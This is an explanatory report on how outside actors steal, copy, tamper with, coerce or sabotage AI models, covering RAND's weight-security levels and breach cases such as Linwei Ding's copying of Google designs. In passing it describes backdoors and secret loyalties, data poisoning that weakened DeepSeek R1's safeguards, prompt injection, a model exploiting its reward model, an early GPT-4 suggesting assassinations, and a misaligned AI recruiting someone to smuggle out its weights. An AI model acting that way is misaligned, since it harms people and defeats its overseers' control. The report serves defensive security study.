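# Interference by outside actors in the development of aligned AI

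## What outside interference is and how safety frameworks classify it

Outside interference in AI development is an attempt by someone other than the developer to take or copy an AI system without permission, secretly change it, force the developer to change it, or sabotage the work on it. The outsider can be a rival company, a state, a criminal group or a hostile user. Interference can also involve the developer's employees if an outsider recruits them.

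Outside interference is most serious for developers trying to build aligned AI, meaning a system that reliably pursues what its developer legitimately intends. Alignment research deals mostly with faults that arise between a developer and its model, such as badly specified goals or behaviors that training produced by accident. Even if a developer fixed all of these, a third party could still run a stolen copy for other purposes, or could already have tampered with the training data.

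### How a large model is made, and where outsiders can get in

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. A training program adjusts the weights a little each time the model makes a mistake on an example, so that it makes fewer mistakes. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model and train it further. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, divides AI development into stages, from collecting data to updating a model already in use.

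Developers begin by gathering text, images and other material, much of it from the public internet, and filtering out duplicates and harmful content. Anyone can publish on the internet, so an outsider can interfere at this stage without access to the developer's computers. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a small real case from 2025. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on them. Users could then get past the model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests.

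Pre-training comes next and is the largest stage. The developer runs the collected material through the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not yet been refined. To interfere directly at this stage, an outsider needs access to the data centre or to an engineer's account. Some developers rent their computing power, so an attacker can also target the company that supplies it. An attacker can also combine routes. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional scenario set in 2028 in which Chinese intelligence officers trick pre-training engineers into giving up their passwords, study how the company filters its data, and then flood public repositories with material designed to pass the filter.

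In post-training, the developer shapes the base model's behaviour using smaller, mostly private datasets. Methods include supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people or an automatic check judge to be good. This stage takes a lot of human labour, and developers contract out part of it, sometimes to other countries. An outsider can look for a careless supplier to exploit or a worker to bribe.

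Before release, the developer connects the model to other software, such as content filters, web search and a chat window. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, outsiders can reach the model only through its public interface. They can still send it questions and collect the answers, or plant instructions in a web page that it will read, which is called prompt injection. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and retrain it, and the developer cannot recall it. After release, developers gather feedback from users and fine-tune the model again, so a user can try to influence the next version through what they type into the current one.

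### Five kinds of interference and who would want them

Theft means taking a model's weights or the secrets of how to produce them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which gives rival companies and states a motive to steal one. Criminals have a different motive, since they can run a stolen model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what they do with it.

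An outsider can also copy a model's abilities without taking its weights. The usual technique is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because distillation needs a stronger model to imitate, it can narrow a gap but cannot by itself create a lead, so it appeals most to companies that are behind and to the states that back them. The copier has no obligation to reproduce the original's safeguards.

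Tampering is an unauthorised change to a model, its data or its training code. The crudest form tilts a model towards a government's opinions. A backdoor is a subtler form, in which hidden behaviour appears only when the model meets a particular trigger. A secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance someone else's interests, is subtler still. Banerjee and Aarne list states, insiders, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents as the likely attackers. Their 2028 scenario shows why a state might tamper with a model. Intelligence services now break into targets one at a time, whereas a single corrupted coding model could leave flaws in software across a whole economy.

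Coercion targets the people who run an AI system rather than the system itself. A government can threaten a company's contracts or legal position, and a criminal can threaten to publish stolen material. Governments have the most reason to coerce a company when its model refuses work they want done.

Sabotage damages or delays a model or project without taking control of it. It suits a state or company that expects to lose a race and would rather nobody won. Banerjee and Aarne consider state sabotage unlikely at the level of AI they were writing about, because they saw no urgent race between the United States and China for human-level AI and because AI was not yet essential to making weapons. Their judgement rests on motive rather than difficulty, and they expect the motive to grow as AI moves into weapons development. States have sabotaged targets they cared about more, using the Stuxnet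 worm against a nuclear programme and the Triton malware against industrial control systems.

### The security triad

Information security specialists commonly sort attacks by which of three properties they break. Confidentiality means secrets stay secret. Integrity means data and systems stay authentic and free of unauthorised changes. Availability means systems work when people need them.

Stealing model weights is clearly a breach of confidentiality, and inserting a backdoor is one of integrity. Sabotage can breach availability, as when an attacker knocks out a data centre, or integrity, as when an attacker poisons training data to make a model less capable. Banerjee and Aarne classify the second kind under integrity and think it is fairly easy to catch, since ordinary performance tests would show the drop. Distillation fits awkwardly under confidentiality because the copier sees only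 answers that the developer was willing to give out, yet gains a good part of what the developer was protecting.

Defenders have not given confidentiality, integrity and availability equal attention. Outages immediately cost companies money, so they protect availability without prompting. The research organisation RAND has published a detailed guide to confidentiality, which sets out security levels for model weights. Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable guide for integrity.

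Coercion is the form of interference that fits security definitions least well. US federal law, as published on govinfo, defines a security incident as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority", or that breaks the law or a security policy. A government that orders a change to a model may well have lawful authority, and the engineer who then retrains the model has the required permissions, so the access logs look normal. If the order is lawful, the change is not a security incident under this definition, even though the model may have stopped doing what its developer would freely have chosen. Whether the change counts as interference depends on whether the government's demand was legitimate, which is a political question that access controls cannot settle.

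The triad has had to be extended for AI in other ways too. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, published a taxonomy that sorts attacks on machine learning by stage of the life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Slides on the subject by Vassilev list four goals. Three correspond roughly to the triad, with privacy in place of confidentiality, and the fourth is misuse, which means deliberately getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system may do. The slides do not list coercion of the owner as a goal.

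### From Yampolskiy's grid to the International AI Safety Report

Lists of AI dangers have often given outside actors a minor place, partly because safety and security developed as separate fields. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) describes the split. Safety work tries to stop a system from harming the world around it and has mostly assumed that nobody is attacking, while security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. If nobody is attacking, a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in a million times looks like a small safety risk, but an attacker who controls what triggers it can cause it every time. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems reinforced the division by explicitly excluding research on securing them against adversaries. Qi and colleagues argue that security is often a precondition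 for safety, since a successful attack may be what makes a system harmful.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, gives attackers unusual prominence. He classifies dangerous AI by whether it becomes dangerous before or after deployment, and by four causes: on purpose, by mistake, from the environment, and independently, through changes the system makes to itself. He includes several attackers under deliberate harm before deployment: the saboteur with access ("a programmer, tester, even janitor"), hackers and intelligence agencies that alter or steal unfinished code, and anyone who supplies unsafe training data. He suggests that after deployment a hacker could flip a single sign in a friendly system's objective, so that a machine meant to cure cancer would maximise the number of cases. He also imagines an outsider blackmailing the AI itself by threatening something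 it has reason to protect.

Much of the modern list was therefore in print in 2015. However, because the grid sorts by intent, it puts very different people in one cell. A developer who sets out to build a malicious system and a thief who corrupts a well-meant one both act on purpose, but better security helps only against the thief. Yampolskiy was most concerned about the developer, and called malevolent design the most important problem in AI safety. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and taxonomy of AI risks, later used the grid as the first framework for sorting their causes.

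*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the field into malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and matches these to intentional, structural, accidental and internal causes, a set close to Yampolskiy's columns. It lists theft of a model by malicious actors under organisational risks, beside accidental leaks, and its remedies include audits, several layers of defence and first-rate information security. This placement is practical because the developer is the one who can act. However, it also classifies an attack as a kind of accident and leaves the thief's motives and resources to another chapter.

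*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's scheme, which is newer and more openly practical. It groups risks by which party, if any, intends harm, because defences against bad people differ from defences against bad AI. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who instructs the system to do harm against the developer's wishes, while in misalignment it is the AI, which knowingly acts against the developer's intent. Mistakes are harms that the system causes without realising it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, and it treats the security of weights as a defence against misuse. Google DeepMind puts this defence into practice through its Frontier Safety Framework, a published policy on dangerous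 abilities and the protections they call for.

Theft fits this scheme well enough, but tampering is harder to classify. A model with a secret loyalty would knowingly work against its developer, so it would count as misaligned under these definitions, even though the bad intent began with a person. Shah and colleagues say that the four areas overlap and do not cover everything, and they give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights. One of their defences is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does. This would help against tampering whatever its origin.

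The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues) uses three broad classes of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It has no separate class for attacks on AI systems, but covers them in a box within the section on cyberattacks. The box discusses prompt injection, corrupted databases, compromised suppliers and, at most length, tampering during development. According to the report, researchers had trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but nobody had established that an attacker could do it in practice. Some researchers expect hidden objectives to become more sophisticated and harder to find as models improve, while others think security measures will be enough.

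Banerjee and Aarne write that integrity attacks are already happening. The two positions are compatible, because one person weakening one model's refusals with text posted in public is a much easier attack than planting a hidden aim that survives a leading developer's training and testing. Evidence for the easier attack is only weak evidence for the harder one.

### A well-aligned model in the wrong hands

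Interference can create an alignment problem that better training cannot fix. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls it the bad principal problem. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. If an AI system is aligned with a principal who wants to misuse it, better alignment makes matters worse. The paper's example is a totalitarian government that uses AI for mass surveillance. Alignment makes the system more useful to that government. It also makes accidents less likely, so the government has less reason to hold back from using it.

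The problem does not arise in every case of misuse. When a member of the public asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, the principal is the company that built it, and the company does not want it to help. A chatbot more aligned with the company will therefore refuse more of these requests. Guest and colleagues give the contrasting example of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which had been trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as an opponent of AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them.

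Theft turns the harmless case into the harmful one, because the thief becomes the principal. Guest and colleagues argue that anyone with the weights can cheaply make a copy aligned to themselves. They cite Lermen and colleagues, who in 2023 largely removed language models' safety features for hundreds of dollars on consumer computers. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend that only a few parties hold the weights of very powerful models and that the public use those models through an interface.

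That evidence is narrower than the claim, because removing a model's refusals does not give it new aims. For most kinds of misuse, though, a thief only needs a model that no longer refuses. The argument also depends on the developer being a better principal than whoever would replace it. Guest and colleagues chose examples that almost everyone would call misuse, and they concede that the term could also cover a well-meaning but mistaken principal.

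An outside actor can also become a model's principal without theft, by downloading a model whose weights are public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) puts such models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. If that is right, a thief gains a head start of some months over someone who waits and downloads. That could matter a great deal to a state in an AI race but rather little to a fraudster.

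### When one model trains or checks another

Many alignment methods rely on a helper, a second model that trains or inspects the main one. In the most common example, people rate a model's answers. Ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so the developer trains a helper, called a reward model, to predict them, and then trains the main model to score well with the helper. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that such methods fail if the main model can exploit the helper. If the reward model gives high marks to some kinds of nonsense, as real ones have, training pushes the main model towards that nonsense. This can happen even if the main model isn't trying to trick the helper, because training favours whatever scores highest.

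The severity of this problem depends on how well the main model can exploit its helper and how strongly training pushes it to try. FAR.AI rated the risk high for reward models and for schemes in which AI systems help people judge work they could not judge alone. It rated the risk low to medium for training a model only to imitate human examples, and for tools that inspect a model without supplying its training signal.

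The argument assumes that helpers will stay exploitable, and the best evidence for that came from the board game Go. Researchers trained an opponent against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games. Go is a narrow test, but the result is telling because Go programs are built to withstand opponents. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that the problem will be solved before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance that it will be solved afterwards and a 35% chance that it never will be. It described these estimates as subjective and counted the problem as solved if attackers could no longer cause a catastrophe in practice.

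It also assumes that people will not correct the helper in time. Developers usually keep updating a reward model as the main model learns, so the reward model only has to be right about the answers the main model is currently giving. This works as long as human raters notice the exploit. FAR.AI worried that the main model might find new exploits faster than people could correct them, or might learn to fool people too. It preferred to design training that tolerates a faulty helper, for instance by using several independent checks and keeping the main model from querying them.

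Most of this danger comes from inside the training process, and FAR.AI thought the outside threat was easier to handle. A developer can cut a young system off from the internet or restrict who uses it, whereas a helper has to interact with the model it trains. Even a capable system with good intentions would be an attractive target for states if they could still trick it into acting against its users. The same weakness is a risk during development, because someone who can fool the model that screens training data can get poisoned material past it.

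Developers rely on AI helpers more than they did in 2023. According to Casper and colleagues, the leading companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including in safety evaluations, and the companies' staff may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

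## RAND's security levels: protecting model weights from theft

RAND (2024) wrote *Securing AI Model Weights* to give AI companies and governments shared terms for discussing how well a developer protects its models. The guide lists ways to steal a model's weights, estimates which attackers could use each one, and describes five levels of defence, SL1 to SL5.

RAND focused on weights because they cost a great deal to produce and very little to use. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the words and pieces of words a model processes).

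Weights are also easier to guard than the other valuable parts of a model. The architecture, the structure the weights fit into, is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and much of the training data is public. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a thief has to move a very large file without anyone noticing. The guide covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights, not data poisoning or other tampering.

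### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND sorts 38 methods of attack, which it calls attack vectors, into nine categories. Some exploit a zero-day, which is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about. Others target an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. Others use a side channel, which is an unintended signal, such as the radio waves a computer gives off, from which an attacker can work out what the machine is processing.

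| Category | Attack vectors |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Known flaws that the victim has not patched; reported flaws with no full patch; individual zero-days; a large supply of zero-days |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking people; cracking passwords; using exposed credentials; widening access already gained |
| Undermining access control | Weak encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors in security products; bugs in access-control code; secret material that breaks a protocol |
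| Bypassing the security system | Wrong settings; less secure copies of the data; less secure ways to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | Existing flaws in machine-learning software; flaws planted in that software; prompts that make a system run code; model extraction; distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Reaching air-gapped networks; side channels; eavesdropping and wiretaps |
| Physical access | Reaching sensitive machines; planting portable devices; reaching devices kept elsewhere; evading entry controls; breaking into protected hardware; armed break-in; military takeover |
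| Supply chain | Services and equipment; outside code; vendors that hold information |
| Human intelligence | Bribes; extortion; placing a job candidate; leverage over the organisation; access that the organisation itself approves |

RAND included an attack method if it found evidence of a real attack, if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public, or if most experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work. Many of the methods are mundane. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began when attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a patch came out. RAND also points to a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

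Attackers already use several of these methods against people who work in AI. *China-linked hackers posed as former US officials, Anthropic employee* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the hackers used these false identities to approach policy researchers and then tried to get into the researchers' cloud accounts. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room. It also quotes a stock market filing in which Anthropic said that people using false identities keep applying for its jobs and warned that states and competitors could pressure employees.

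Strong protection against one category does not make up for weakness in another. A developer with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer, or to someone who finds a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server.

### Which attackers could use each method

RAND divides attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. OC1 covers amateurs, and also experienced hackers who attack at random. OC2 covers professional hackers who put moderate effort into a target. OC3 includes well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. OC4 covers standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies. The most capable countries can carry out such operations more than 100 times a year.

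OC5 covers the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such an operation as comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same intelligence agency can mount an OC4 attack on one company and an OC5 attack on another.

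RAND interviewed 32 experts to estimate which classes of attacker could use which attack vectors. They included security specialists from government and industry, staff from leading AI companies, and independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. RAND asked them to rate the feasibility of each vector for each class from 1 (low) to 5 (high). It then asked them to correct draft scores and held workshops where they could debate in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are RAND's judgement of where opinion centred, not averages. RAND disregarded opinions that conflicted with documented attacks.

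Each score is the rough likelihood that the most capable attackers in a given class could carry out the method in a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attackers closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. The score also reflects whether they would accept the cost and the risk.

RAND used the scores to assign each defence to a security level. If a method scores above 1 for OC4 but not for any weaker class, the defence against it first appears at SL4. RAND did not apply this rule mechanically, and revised the levels over several rounds with the experts. Eight of the 38 methods are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so a company that worries only about criminals may never have considered them.

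The scores cannot show how likely a particular developer is to have its weights stolen. Each score is for one attempt at a single step against an average company. A real theft combines several steps, the target may have much better defences, and a state that keeps trying is more likely to succeed than the score suggests. The experts disagreed most about OC4 and OC5, where public evidence is scarcest, and agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

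RAND thought its estimates were more likely to be too low than too high. Many of its national security experts said the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. The cost of an attack can also be misleading, because a state that has already built its tools pays little to reuse them. RAND assumed the attacker was a foreign state acting in secret. A developer would find its weights much harder to protect if its own government were willing to raid it.

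The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024, and attackers have since begun using AI. Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Breaking into a company is much easier than stealing its weights, but the case suggests that small teams can now do what once took larger ones.

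### What each level requires

Each security level is meant to stop the class of attacker with the same number, and includes every measure from the levels below it.

| Level | Main additions | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs, basic staff training | – |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | – |
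| SL3 | Fewer people with access, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat programme, continual test attacks | 2 |
| SL4 | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for employees, vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers | 8 |

SL2 mostly means applying ordinary good practice everywhere. It does not protect against employees, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. From SL3 upwards, the developer has to assume that an attacker already has some undetected access, which is why RAND asks for independent layers of defence. At SL4, the developer builds its most important protections into hardware instead of trusting software for them.

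RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" stop the attackers each level is meant to address, but SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the attackers at its level. In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### From the training cluster to the serving machines

During training, a developer at SL3 keeps the data centre guarded or locked at all times and searches it for intruders and hidden devices. Only a small amount of trusted code may access the weights. SL4 adds confidential computing, in which the hardware decrypts data only inside a protected part of the processor. At SL5, nobody enters the data centre unsupervised, and the developer disables most communication in the hardware itself. Engineers also have to prove mathematically that key hardware components behave as designed.

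The developer then moves the finished weights to storage. At SL3, it manages them centrally on dedicated machines. Sensitive access needs approval from more than one person, and software monitors for unusual activity. SL5 requires the developer to disconnect the storage network from the outside world and to keep no spare keys or recovery procedures, since an attacker could exploit them.

Between these two levels, SL4 introduces a physical limit on how fast data can leave the weight storage. Copying a one-terabyte file through a connection limited to 10 kilobytes a second would take more than three years. The same connection could carry about 1,700 English words a second, which is plenty for a small research team but far too little for a chatbot with millions of users. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and had almost no side effects,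 while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

Before release, researchers need to use the weights to fine-tune the model or study how it works. At SL3, they do so through software that lets them run the model but makes it hard to copy. SL4 requires specialised hardware for every connection to the outside. It also requires a delay so that somebody can review what is happening.

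Finally, the developer copies the weights to the machines that answer the public's questions. At SL3 it limits how many answers one account can request and blocks queries that look malicious, which makes it harder to reconstruct the model from its answers. At SL5 every answer takes the same amount of time to compute, so that attackers learn nothing from the timing.

Model weights are hardest to protect while the model is serving the public, because the machines have to be online. RAND exempts this use from SL5's complete isolation, but it did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND's later *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities. They would use data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction, and communication rules checked by mathematical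 proof. Operators would have to accept limited connectivity and software they could not freely change.

### Why ideas are harder to guard than files

A developer can protect its weights perfectly and still lose the knowledge of how to produce them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to this knowledge, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. A thief who learned several years' worth of such methods could skip much of the work.

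Defences suited to model weights rely on the weights being one very large file in a known place. A research insight may be only a sentence or a few lines of code, and it sits in documents, chat messages and people's heads. Limits on outgoing data don't stop it from leaking through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors and define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. Their experts rated human and organisational routes as highly feasible even for the weakest class, because many leaks require no skill from the attacker. For example, an employee might reveal too much in a conference talk.

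The main proposed remedy is compartmentalisation, which gives each person and system only part of the knowledge. ISL1 and ISL2 require little beyond good security habits. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying information, separate sections of the network and a programme against insider threats. At ISL4 and ISL5, a developer may need isolated, shielded facilities and government-standard vetting, and may have to restrict where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

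Some companies have begun to restrict access to parts of their offices. Constantin, drawing on a Financial Times article, describes "tented spaces" and turnstiles at OpenAI. At Meta, staff from outside the Superintelligence Lab cannot enter its building, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

A developer can aim for different security levels for its weights and its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for ideas, if the developer thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. The choice depends partly on which attackers the developer fears. A criminal group can run stolen weights but probably could not afford to train a leading model from stolen ideas, whereas a state with its own data centres could use both. Weights can also reveal some of the ideas behind them, so protecting the ideas requires protecting the weights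 too.

### The SL5 standard

RAND left much of SL5 for others to develop. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025, published a first draft of a standard in March 2026. The group wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

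Thiergart and colleagues propose an air-gapped network that can span several sites. Only machines in its "weight enclaves" have direct access to the most sensitive models. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent theft of the weights even if the other defences fail. Anything too large for the limit has to leave on encrypted drives, which could make training one model across distant data centres impractical.

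Thiergart and colleagues also want accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, to keep the weights secret even from the computer in which the chips are installed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips fall short of this because they rely on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and commercial chips are generally not designed to resist physical attack. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies have to discuss them with chipmakers while a chip is still being designed.

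People with the most sensitive access would be interviewed, intensively monitored and restricted in their later employment. Only they could enter the most protected areas unescorted, but they would have to work in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government help.

The draft covers integrity and availability as well as theft, which partly fills the gap in integrity guidance that Banerjee and Aarne described. Developers would hold all outside data in a separate area until software and people had checked it for poisoned material. However, nobody can yet reliably detect material poisoned by a skilled attacker, and Thiergart and colleagues say this will require a breakthrough.

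The standard is designed for developing and training models and for using them inside the company, but it does not solve the problem of serving the public from online machines. Thiergart and colleagues chose this focus because they expect more of leading models' value to come from automating AI research than from answering customers. If so, a company could keep its best model offline and still profit from it.

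### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

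Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because much of the difference between SL2 and SL3, such as how many people can reach the weights and how closely that access is monitored, can't be seen from outside. An outside reviewer could miss gaps as well as protections.

Anthropic's own account is not much more favourable. In its August 2026 risk report, the company described protections against criminals, political hackers and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers using new chains of zero-days, and said that no leading developer, including Anthropic, could stop them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, lists ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to weights, and a rule that only approved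 programs may run. Some of these resemble measures that RAND places at SL4. But because the levels are cumulative, a company can have some SL4 protections and still fall short of SL3. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders is consistent with a rating at or slightly below that level.

There is less evidence on OpenAI, and it comes mostly from the Financial Times's sources and Rosen's judgement. Earlier in 2026, another commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also put the leading companies at roughly SL3. Given these accounts, it is unlikely that either company could reliably stop a capable state, but it remains unclear whether each has fully reached SL3.

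Anthropic expects protecting model weights to become harder. It is adding computing power from several suppliers, some of which have weaker security than others. Developers are also making it harder to copy models by distillation or to use them anonymously, which makes theft relatively more attractive.

### Can any defence stop a determined state?

Some of RAND's experts believed that no system could significantly obstruct an OC5 operation. Many past breaches support this view. RAND lists US intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the victims of severe breaches, and all of them had invested heavily in security. Other experts thought that SL3 would be enough against every attacker. Such wide disagreement suggests that nobody has good evidence about the top of the scale.

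Defences can be useful even if they sometimes fail. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer at SL4 would force such a state to use one of its few OC5 operations to steal the model's weights. This protection helps less if the model is among the things the state wants most.

The size of the weights also helps the defender. A thief has to get terabytes out, and a physical limit on outgoing data still works after an attacker has taken over the software. Older cases such as Stuxnet do not reflect this advantage, because the attackers only had to get a small program into an isolated nuclear site. The size of the weights does not help against sabotage or the theft of ideas, and an insider could still try to leave with the weights on a drive.

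The time a theft takes may also help the defender. An OC5 operation takes years, while Casper and colleagues estimate that public models trail the best closed ones by a year at most. A theft that takes two years to prepare therefore yields little if the target is a particular model. But a state can establish access in advance and wait for a model worth taking, and RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years.

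The argument that SL5 is achievable depends on designs that nobody has tested against a real OC5 attack. In an essay for IFP, a US think tank, people who worked on RAND's guide have called for a national effort to reach SL5.

### The cost to research

Strict security can slow the work it is supposed to protect. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and company culture. Some insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta also quotes Rosen, who said that better protection would mean isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can see. Those steps could delay new models, and if only one company took them, it might fall behind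 its rivals.

RAND argues that most researchers need to use the weights but not to copy them. A well-designed interface lets many people run and study a model while very few can access the weights file. This works best for routine tasks. It helps less when researchers keep changing the training code, since under the SL5 standard every new version would have to be tested and signed before it could run in an enclave. Keeping ideas secret conflicts with research even more, because researchers make progress partly by talking to one another.

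Developers can limit the cost by reserving the strictest measures for their most dangerous models. The SL5 Task Force's plan to prepare now and decide later follows the same reasoning, although preparation is expensive and a six-month switch could come too late if a model turned out to be more capable than expected. Competition is a harder problem because each company has a reason to wait for the others. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to". A requirement for all American developers would remove the disadvantage of going first at home, but they would still fear falling behind China.

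## Three breaches: Google's chip secrets, Mercor and Claude Mythos Preview

Three breaches that became public between 2024 and 2026 show how people have got past AI companies' defences. A Google engineer copied designs for AI data centres while setting up a company in China. Criminals attacked Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Unauthorised users then got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. No model weights appear to have been taken in any of these cases.

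### How Linwei Ding copied Google's designs

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential designs. The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) alleges that he began uploading them to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and had moved more than 1,000 files by 2 May 2023.

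Google used software to monitor transfers out of its network. Ding got around it by copying text from the original files into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those. This took no hacking skill because design documents, unlike model weights, are small enough to copy and paste.

The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the more than 2,000 pages of documents that Ding took. They covered Google's own AI chips, its systems for using other companies' chips, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. This material could save a competitor time in building the machines to train its own models, though nobody could use it to run Google's. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's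 technology.

It is unclear whether an outsider recruited Ding. In June 2022, less than a month after the first upload, he received emails indicating that Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, had offered to make him its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. By May 2023 he had founded his own would-be competitor in China, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about the offer or his company.

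### How Google found out

Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave Google. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy. He did not mention the earlier uploads, and Google did not yet know about them. He resigned on 26 December. According to the trial evidence, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before that, so he must have done it after signing the statement.

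Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It suspended his access, searched his past network activity and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the earliest of which was 19 months old. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days while Ding was in China. Ding had already booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home the day before the flight.

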